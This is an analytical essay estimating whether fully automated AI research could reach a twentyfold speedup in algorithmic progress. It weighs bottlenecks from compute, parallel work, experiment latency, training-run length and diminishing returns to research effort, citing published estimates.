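A company could free up some computing power for experiments by serving fewer customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and running its products in 2025. If a tenth of the R&D share went to final training runs, as in 2024, about 45% of the company's compute was left for experiments and other research. Greenblatt guesses that an automated company would use 60% for experiments. That would raise the ceiling on the multiplier by about a third, but the company would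 lose most of its revenue.

The supply of chips is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, when researchers had both more chips and more help from coding agents. We can't tell from this record how much the agents contributed. Companies that automate their research while buying chips at this rate could speed up more than calculations that hold compute fixed suggest. But human researchers could use the new chips too, so the pace of progress would rise by more than the multiplier.

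## Would parallel work, slow steps and hard tasks keep it below 20x?

Several limits besides a chip shortage could hold the multiplier down. Some research tasks may be too hard for AI systems to speed up, thousands of AI researchers may get in each other's way, and a large training run takes months however clever its designers are. We can isolate the effect of these limits by assuming that the pace of progress keeps rising with the square root of labour.

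### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. Computer scientists first used it for programs that run on several processors, but it applies equally well to research:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets. If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous, the speedup is 1 / 0.1, or 10x. The speedup can exceed 20x only if the untouched part is under 5% of the work. Making 95% of the work 100 times faster isn't enough, because 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095) is only about 17x.

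These figures count everything that takes up calendar time as work, including waiting for experiments. If we count only what researchers do, the condition is much stricter. Under the square-root rule, a 20x speedup requires 400 times the labour, so the part of researchers' work that AI can't speed up would have to be under 0.25%, or six minutes of a 40-hour week.

The AI researcher Leo Gao uses the law to explain why AI assistants may speed up research less than people hope. Gao expects the assistants to make some tasks 100 times faster and many others twice as fast, and to be useless for the rest. If the tasks that become 100 times faster take up only a tenth of researchers' time today, speeding up those tasks alone can't make research more than about 1.1 times faster. Gao thinks the real gain would be a bit larger than the law implies, because people do more of a task when it becomes easier.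 If AI makes reviewing the literature almost effortless, researchers will review it more thoroughly.

Greenblatt made a stronger version of this point in reply to someone who thought a large speedup would require automating at least 90% of research. Suppose a company splits its effort equally between two lines of research, either of which can produce the progress it wants. AI makes one of them 30 times faster and doesn't help with the other. By Amdahl's law, the company speeds up by less than 2x. But if it moved everyone to the first line, it could go more than ten times faster, depending on how soon that line's returns diminish. Greenblatt guesses that shifts like this make about a twofold difference in practice.

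Amdahl's law assumes that researchers always need the same mix of tasks, so it gives the most pessimistic answer. If AI makes 90% of research tasks 100 times faster, the law gives an uplift of 9x. In Kwa's simplest model, which lets researchers do more of the fast tasks, the uplift is 100^0.9, or 63x. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of bottlenecks from slow tasks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. The choice of model matters less for the 20x question, because the square-root rule turns uplifts of 9x and 63x into multipliers of 3 and 8. A company that had automated 90% of its research would probably be well short of 20x, even if its researchers shifted towards the fast tasks.

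Full automation removes this limit by definition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that if essential tasks remain that AI can't do, growth slows in the longer term because people become the limiting factor, however quickly AI improves at everything else.

After full automation, the remaining obstacle is that some tasks might go more slowly than others. AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times faster than people on average, but if 5% of the work went at human speed and the rest at 50x, the overall speed would be only 14x. If that 5% went at ten times human speed, the overall speed would be 42x. So AI systems don't have to be equally fast at everything, but being as slow as people at a few tasks would greatly reduce the overall speed.

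### Which tasks would come last?

Choosing what to work on is the hard task most likely to keep the speedup below 20x. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with research ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. One participant's reason was that most ideas are mediocre and only a few have a large effect.

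Kirgis and colleagues found the same divide in an experiment summarised in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, were bad at backing out of dead ends, and responded uncreatively to flaws in a research design. Two projects are a small sample, but the result fits with OpenAI's researchers still supplying most of the central ideas.

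Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, work out what happens when AI can find only the easier ideas. They compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach,

apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

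The x terms are spending on humans (H) and agents (A), and the r terms are how quickly each finds apples. The first half of the formula covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second half covers the high ones. Spending more on agents doesn't shrink the second half.

For example, suppose agents can find 60% of the remaining improvements, and people find 10% of what remains each year. A large number of cheap agents would quickly find their 60%, as many as people would find in almost nine years. After that the agents would find nothing, and progress would return to the human pace. The measured multiplier would be nearly 10 over the first year and 1 over the second.

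In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of agents produces a single jump, whereas most models of automated research have AI speed up progress permanently. Running more of the same agents adds little. They write that one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans."

Some evidence for this comes from early 2026. Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving a small training program. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking, since they were mostly adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two contributions from AI systems gave improvements of about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, which came from original human research, gave 21%.

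Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a given problem. If each generation is worth a month and a company produces a new one every two months, the agents working alone would add six months of progress a year, for a multiplier of 1.5. Reaching 20x this way would require each generation to be worth more than three years of human research. This calculation leaves out the help agents give to human researchers, which probably matters more at present.

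The range of tasks agents can do has grown quickly since then. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of Pro-level computing on each. It's hard to call those problems low-hanging fruit, though a correct proof is easier to recognise than a promising research direction. The apple-picking model still allows a 20x multiplier after full automation, when AI systems can reach every apple that people can, but it implies that a big speedup shortly before then could be a one-off jump.

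### More researchers at once

Once AI systems can do all the work, a company can run hundreds of thousands of them, but it has to find something useful for each one to do. In most models of automated research, every doubling of the number of researchers raises the pace by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds that implausible, because engineers at a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many it hired. They would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

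In Trammell's alternative, progress also depends on parallelisation technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is an example. The amount of research a company can do at any moment is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology to use them all at once. Trammell suspects that researchers have usually been scarcer, so we can learn little from historical data about what happens when they become plentiful.

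A company can improve its parallelisation technology, but that takes research too. If parallelisation improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. In that case the multiplier could reach 20, but it could not grow indefinitely.

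We can calculate how much crowding could reduce the multiplier on the first day. The table keeps AutomatedCorp's 50x speed and 2.5x quality factor fixed, and varies the value of its extra staff.

| Parallelisation exponent λ | What 50 times the staff is worth | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (extra copies add nothing) | 1x | 11 |
| 0.3 (Greenblatt's allowance) | 3.2x | 20 |
| 0.5 | 7.1x | 30 |
| 0.7 | 15x | 44 |

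If each AI researcher were that fast and that good, the multiplier would be about 11 even with no benefit from the extra copies. Crowding could therefore keep it below 20, but not below about 11.

### How quickly do extra agents stop helping?

Naam argues that extra agents help much less than models of automated research assume. In Naam's reading, the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse, so each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds no more than the last one did. Naam contrasts this with Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling research labour makes software progress 2.6 times as fast.

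The 20x estimate rests on less generous assumptions. With λ at 0.3 and the square-root rule, doubling the pace would take about 100 times as many researchers. Naam's evidence is a much bigger problem for theories in which a growing population of AI researchers keeps progress accelerating than it is for the 20x estimate.

Naam also points out that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The gap may have little to do with crowding, since the number of experiments depends on chips, and agents also use tokens to write code and analyse results. A count of experiments also doesn't show how much researchers learned from each one.

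Anthropic's tests of its Opus 5.5 model provide more direct evidence. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that the largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. So the extra agents mostly got the same result sooner. Naam likewise concludes that extra agents are more useful for speed than for solving harder problems, and the multiplier measures speed. The result also suggests that a small team of very fast agents could do much of what a large team does, because thinking faster is like having more time.

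Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as economists find for human teams. If that range held for 200,000 researchers, the multiplier would be between 30 and 44. But nobody has measured λ for a research organisation of that size, and Anthropic's results suggest that it falls as teams grow.

The largest team of AI agents to solve a famous problem in 2026 leaves it unclear how much parallel work speeds up research. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A single agent would need about a hundred years to work as many hours. But OpenAI's Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents, had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 of them and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Understanding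 AI reports that Brown gave teamwork less than a tenth of the credit and emphasised the power of the model itself. Brown didn't expect agent teams to speed up AI research 100-fold any time soon, but didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

Other comparisons of teams with single agents have had mixed results. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests in which a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team with the same computing budget, partly because agents lose information when they hand work to each other. Those tests used older models on text-only reasoning problems. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley later found that teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and much of AI research consists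 of such tasks.

How large a team can grow also depends on how easily its work can be divided. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the team wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for about $20,000. Anthropic found that agents searching for security flaws built their own tools and learned to specialise. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can carry on. Anthropic says coordination gets much harder when agents depend on each other's work, as they do in large software projects.

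Large groups of agents can also struggle to agree. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. Sixteen agents did best, and larger groups split into rival camps. An automated company wouldn't need 200,000 researchers to agree on everything, so the number 16 means little in itself. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and they can reinforce those mistakes by talking to each other. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that in related experiments, teams of different models outperformed teams of identical ones. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of agents that think differently from each other.

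Trammell expects this to improve, since companies can reshape an AI system far more easily than a human brain and could eventually build teams more diverse than any human one. Even before then, new copies of an AI researcher start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

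A company could test where extra agents stop helping. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking doesn't speed up a computation. Trammell notes that some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once without necessarily finishing any of them sooner. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once, because there would be 2^(10 trillion) of them even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers could take only two values.

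If an idea takes ten week-long experiments to develop, and each depends on the result of the one before, it will take ten weeks however fast the researchers think. To develop it 20 times faster, they would have to cut each experiment to about eight hours.

Experiments can sometimes be finished sooner by running them on more chips. In Greenblatt's example, training a model as capable as GPT-4 takes a week on 100 chips and would ideally take about eight hours on 2,000. The company would still complete the same number of experiments each week, because each would use more chips for less time. In practice, chips lose time exchanging data, so this works only up to a point. Smaller experiments are also quicker, and they can sometimes help predict how a larger model will behave. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as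 much computing power.

### Could a company wait three months for each new model?

The largest training runs are harder to shorten. They can take three months or more, and at a multiplier of 20 a three-month run spans five years' worth of algorithmic progress. The finished model would miss nearly all the training methods researchers discovered during the run. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the leading companies' runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027, but at 20x even runs of today's length would have this problem.

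Long training runs affect the initial speedup less than they affect how it changes afterward. AI researchers can keep finding better algorithms during a run, but they can't benefit from a smarter model until its training is finished.

One way around this is to keep improving the model the company already has, with repeated rounds of post-training and better tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved a model in particular domains as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using 100 times. But these gains may run out, and Forethought accepts that every approach without long training runs might fail to keep progress going.

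The company could also shorten its training runs and accept smaller gains in capability. In Forethought's example, runs take two months and better methods make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Training time would keep falling if the company repeated this, so Forethought expects long runs to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

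Cutting a run from 90 days to four and a half on the same chips leaves a twentieth of the training compute. Better methods would make up for that loss in about 60 days at the GPT-2 rate of 2.5x a year, sped up 20 times. The company would lose two months of improvement in its best model once, and could then train a new model every week. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some methods, like the transformer, save less compute in smaller runs.

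Using more chips for each run would avoid that loss. If large training runs normally get a fifth of the company's chips, as Greenblatt assumes, giving one run all the chips would shorten it from 90 days to 18 at best. But the company would have to switch off its AI researchers and stop its experiments until the run finished. It could instead start a new run every few weeks, before the previous one ended. New models would then arrive more often, though each run would get fewer chips and each model would still be months out of date when finished.

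## How fast do improvements in AI software get harder to find?

A company could overcome every obstacle described so far, begin with a twentyfold speedup, and still slow down within months because its researchers had used up the easy improvements. But each improvement also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and economists have a standard way of measuring that.

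### The standard model of research

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves. The exponent λ is the parallelisation exponent from earlier sections, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional pace of progress:

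growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0.6 and a team doubles efficiency while staying the same size, its pace of improvement falls by a third. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effort needed to keep up the original pace by 2^(1/r), where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. That multiplier is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 1.4 if r is 2.

Once AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. At r = 1, that is exactly the extra effort it needs, and progress continues at the same rate. If r is above 1, the company needs less than twice the effort, so it has some to spare and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, the new researchers can't make up for the extra difficulty and progress slows down. (This assumes that useful effort grows in proportion to efficiency, although smarter researchers might add more than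 that.)

In a simple example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The company can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling takes longer than the last only if the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers.

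In the simplest case, we can work out r from two growth rates. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

If efficiency grew 10% a year while effort grew 20% a year, r would be 0.5.

### Evidence from the US economy and a chess program

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which compared research effort with its results in the whole US economy and in several industries. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research labour over time. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of 0.32, which means that each doubling of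 productivity multiplied the effort needed by almost nine.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) refitted the model to the same data. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27. Their more careful method gives 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

That precision depends on assuming that more research speeds up progress. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits implied that extra research slows progress. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data distinguish λ from β only about as well as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of effort affects productivity at all.

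The productivity of a whole economy is also a poor guide to software. Erdil and colleagues found much better data on Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They converted its rating gains into equivalent gains in computing power, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work, reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The true value is therefore probably below 1 but could be slightly above.

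The chess estimate has the best data, and Epoch AI gives it the most weight. But it counts tests, which is closer to counting experiments than counting researchers. An automated company would have far more researchers but the same chips, so it couldn't expand its testing in the same way.

### Estimates for AI research

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. They started from a wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that single rate. Their central estimates are 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true. All four exceed 1, but none by a statistically significant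 margin.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. They also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their three central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1.

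They also tried measuring effort directly from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute grew 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If we give compute two-thirds of the weight, as they do, and use continuous growth rates,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Cunningham and colleagues reach almost the same answer from industry-wide figures. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1.

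| Field | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | R&D spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy, refitted | R&D spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Stockfish chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Range includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
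| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Range includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | Range includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning, newer estimates | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
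| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Industry staff and compute | About 1 | – | Cunningham and colleagues |

Most of the estimates for AI are above 1, but they aren't independent. The two sets of estimates based on publications share a method, and Ho helped produce both. Davidson and Houlden say their work and Forethought's both draw heavily on the 2024 estimates, so agreement between these works adds little to the original evidence. The estimates that measure effort by staff and compute are also lower than the one that counts papers on language models.

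### Should the estimates be higher or lower?

In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson treat Epoch AI's figure for computer vision as a starting point. They point out that it measures how efficiently researchers can train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. The two can improve at different rates, though in image recognition the rates were almost the same. The efficiency of running models doubled every 15 months, and that of training them every 16.

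For language models, Eth and Davidson also expect the two rates to be similar, and they think the usual estimates are too low. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, but that figure leaves out improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompting and tools. The cost of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They estimate a doubling time of about six months for both. With the same growth in effort, this would raise Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 to about 2.4.

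Later evidence doesn't support that increase for the efficiency of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removed most of the effect of profit margins by looking only at open models, then adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining gain was about 3x a year, close to the usual figure for training. So basing r on the efficiency of running models instead of training them probably leaves it about where it was. Improvements after the initial training could still raise r.

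Eth and Davidson also argue for a higher r because better software gives AI systems new abilities, which they consider more important than doing the same work with less computing power. An estimate that measures only efficiency misses most of this benefit, and new abilities could make AI researchers more productive as well as more numerous. But Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, so even a correct estimate of r from past data might hold for only part of the first year.

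### Researchers or chips?

Research labour and computing power grew together throughout the period these estimates cover. After full automation, labour would grow much faster than computing power, so an r estimated from the growth of both inputs is too high for a company that can increase only one.

Ho and Whitfill show that the correction could cut the effective value of r by two-thirds, if labour's weight in research is one-third and computing power for experiments stays fixed. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.63, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs would become 0.32. These values are all well below 1, so progress would slow down after automation.

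The equal weights used earlier in this report are less pessimistic, but they still reduce 1.9 to 0.95. Anyone who uses the square-root rule to get a 20x multiplier must also accept the weight of one-half it gives labour. With that weight and a fixed supply of experiments, progress keeps speeding up only if r is above 2, and only the estimate for SAT solvers is that high. If labour and chips are harder to substitute for each other than the rule assumes, the pace eventually depends on the number of experiments alone, and no value of r can keep it accelerating.

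However, better methods may also let experiments need less compute, as Davidson argues. If the number of useful experiments doubled whenever efficiency doubled, both inputs would grow and the full value of r would apply. If only near-frontier experiments were useful, the reduced value would apply. So the dispute over small experiments affects both how big a speedup would be at the start and how long it would last. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r with equal weights could be anywhere between 0.95 and 1.9, depending on how useful small experiments are.

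Epoch AI doesn't regard its own estimates as strong evidence that software alone could sustain an acceleration, even though most of them are above 1. Its reason is that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly fast rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, software progress would be harder without new hardware.

### Who counts as a researcher?

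Counting papers or authors is difficult because we have to decide which ones helped. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information bypass layers of the model. These connections owe a lot to earlier work in computer vision, which a count of language papers would leave out. But adding every computer vision paper would include many that never helped language models.

The choice of how to measure effort matters because r depends on how fast effort grew. If efficiency and effort both tripled every year, r is 1, but if effort only doubled, r is about 1.6. A narrow count of researchers in a new field usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, so narrow counts tend to make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect that their OpenAI figures have this problem because those figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more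 slowly. But outside ideas may be less useful to a leading company if nobody has tested them on large models.

Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty in other fields. They wanted to include the price of light, which has good historical data, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower it, and they couldn't work out whose research to count. They reported the cases in which they were most confident. Critics have since argued that the group's results for computer chips change under other reasonable measures of research effort.

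Counting people also ignores changes in their ability. If AI attracted better researchers as salaries rose, effort grew faster than the number of authors and the true r is lower. If the field expanded by hiring less experienced people, effort grew more slowly than the number of authors and the true r is higher.

The individual estimates of λ and β are even less reliable than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ average 1.40 across three fields, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of improvement by 2.6. They call values above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is still roughly right even if the exponents aren't. Even if it is, a wrong λ would give the wrong speed for any acceleration.

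### How fast did algorithms really improve?

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually infer it from the improvement in AI capabilities that growth in training compute can't explain. Errors in the compute data therefore cause errors in the estimate of progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the eight-month doubling time from more than 200 test results for models released between 2012 and 2023. The first version gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version kept the same central estimate but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, even though it lowered the confidence level from 95% to 90%. If effort grew as assumed, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 0.7 with a doubling time of 22 months and rise to 7.6 with a doubling time of two months.

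The next table applies Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year to several published rates of progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5x | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3x | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 1.0 |
| 10x | All training, Ho's best guess | 2.1 |

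Depending on which of these rates is used, r can be far below 1 or far above it. Ho's interval of 2x to 50x around the 10x guess alone gives values of r from 0.63 to 3.6. Effort may also have grown faster in the recent years that the guess describes, which would lower these values.

Estimates also depend on which models researchers include. Researchers need to know how much compute a developer used, and the leading companies no longer publish this for many of their models. A commenter on MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress thought its headline result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The commenter also noted that its detailed results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000, which suggests the method is very sensitive to small choices.

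Another kind of selection pushes the estimates down. Researchers can measure a reduction in compute only if an older model reached the same level of ability. When a method lets models do something new, researchers have no earlier amount of compute to compare it with. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, whose developers made an existing model much better at useful conversation. It is unclear how many doublings of efficiency that improvement equals.

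The difference between the first two rows of the table comes from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some methods save more compute in larger models. An r based on the largest models is therefore too high for a company whose training runs have stopped growing. If the company could progress only at the small-model rate, r would be 44% of its frontier value, and an estimate of 1.9 would fall to 0.84.

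This is probably too pessimistic, because AI researchers who don't expect to get more chips might find methods that make better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic groups already do this to some extent. We can't infer from the past how many such methods there are, because few people with the resources to find them were looking.

### If progress stayed steady, do extra researchers matter?

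The staff of leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but analysts usually assume a roughly constant rate when they measure algorithmic progress. If many more researchers haven't sped up progress, hundreds of times as much AI labour might not speed it up much either.

Under the model, we should expect steady progress when research effort grows steadily and improvements get harder to find, because the extra researchers keep the pace from falling. If r is 1, λ and β are both 0.6, and efficiency and effort triple every year, the pace stays constant. If the companies had instead frozen their research effort, the pace would have fallen to 60% of its old level after one year and to about a third after three years.

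If λ is 0.6, a sudden tenfold increase in effort would immediately make progress four times faster, because efficiency wouldn't yet have risen and made further improvements harder to find. Past growth in staff took years, during which researchers used up many of the easier improvements. Full automation could bring a much larger increase in effort within months. So a steady pace in the past is compatible with a large initial speedup, whatever the value of r.

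Progress would also have been steady if extra researchers made no difference and improvements didn't get harder to find. In that case, λ and β would both be zero, and automation wouldn't speed up research at all. As the US data show, smooth growth in both effort and efficiency isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled counts against the second one, if METR is right to credit AI with most of the speedup.

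Progress may not have been steady anyway. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster that October. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The index also reflects growth in compute, so the index alone doesn't measure how much algorithms contributed.

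If algorithmic progress did speed up, dividing the two growth rates underestimates r. The division works only when extra effort exactly offsets extra difficulty, and accelerating progress means that effort more than offset it. But a single successful idea, such as reasoning training, could produce the same acceleration for a few years without changing how hard later improvements are to find.

AI agents are increasing research labour much faster than hiring ever did, so effort and efficiency may no longer rise together so smoothly. A company that recorded its labour, experiment compute and algorithmic gains each month could now start to estimate λ and β separately. The immediate change in the pace of algorithmic progress would help to estimate λ, and any slowdown after labour levelled off would help to estimate β.

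## How much do smarter and cheaper AI researchers add back?

Better software can let a company run more copies of the same AI researcher on its chips, but it can also make each copy faster or give it better judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean. Davidson and Houlden also count twice the efficiency as twice the research effort, which would be right if more copies were the only gain.

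Extra copies and extra speed are easy to count, but better judgement is much harder to measure because it has no unit. We have to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and we have no past examples of researchers better than the best humans.

### What ten times the effective compute buys

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates what a company would gain from better algorithms once its AI systems match top human researchers. For every tenfold increase in effective compute, the company could run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. In a profession of 2 million people, a gain of one standard deviation would move the median worker from millionth place to about 300,000th, and a gain of five would move them just past the best person in the field.

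Greenblatt expects a mixture because many improvements make a model cheaper or faster without making it more capable. A company that aimed only for capability might get 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations, barely more.

The estimate of 1.2 is based mostly on exams and contests. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and beat it by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, with roughly ten times the compute at each step. Other comparisons suggest larger gains, of 2 to 6 standard deviations based on the link between brain size and IQ in humans, and 2 to 4 based on the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. None of these tests measures research judgement,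 and Greenblatt considers the estimate very uncertain.

Six tenfold gains would turn 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed into about 20 million running at 200 times human speed. Each copy would be about 6 standard deviations better than the best human, a bigger gap than the one between the best person in a large profession and the median. Greenblatt thinks the returns to ability probably don't drop sharply right at the top of the human range, because the best researchers at AI companies are much better than the median ones. But the returns could drop sharply just beyond that range.

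Greenblatt also suggests a check that doesn't involve compute. If AI systems took two years to rise from the level of a median employee to that of the best few, four more years at the same pace should raise them by twice that much. A company could make this calculation when it reached full automation, though it would have to allow for any speedup from AI during those two years.

### How much is better judgement worth?

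Tom Davidson measures a gain in ability by the number of extra copies that would help as much. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation better helps as much as tripling their number, and that this speeds up progress 1.5 times. Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation helps by the same factor. Eventually no number of ordinary researchers could do what the better ones do, so the equivalence is no longer literally true. Davidson accepts this because the method still works as long as extra ability keeps helping at the same rate.

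Davidson's preferred settings imply that ten times the effective training compute speeds up research about fourfold. A second calculation, which combines Greenblatt's estimates with the AI 2027 survey, gives only 2.2x. We can roughly reproduce it from the survey's 6.25x gap between a company of the best researchers and one of median researchers. Greenblatt puts that gap at about 3 standard deviations, so a gain of 1.2 covers 0.4 of it:

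6.25^0.4 ≈ 2.1

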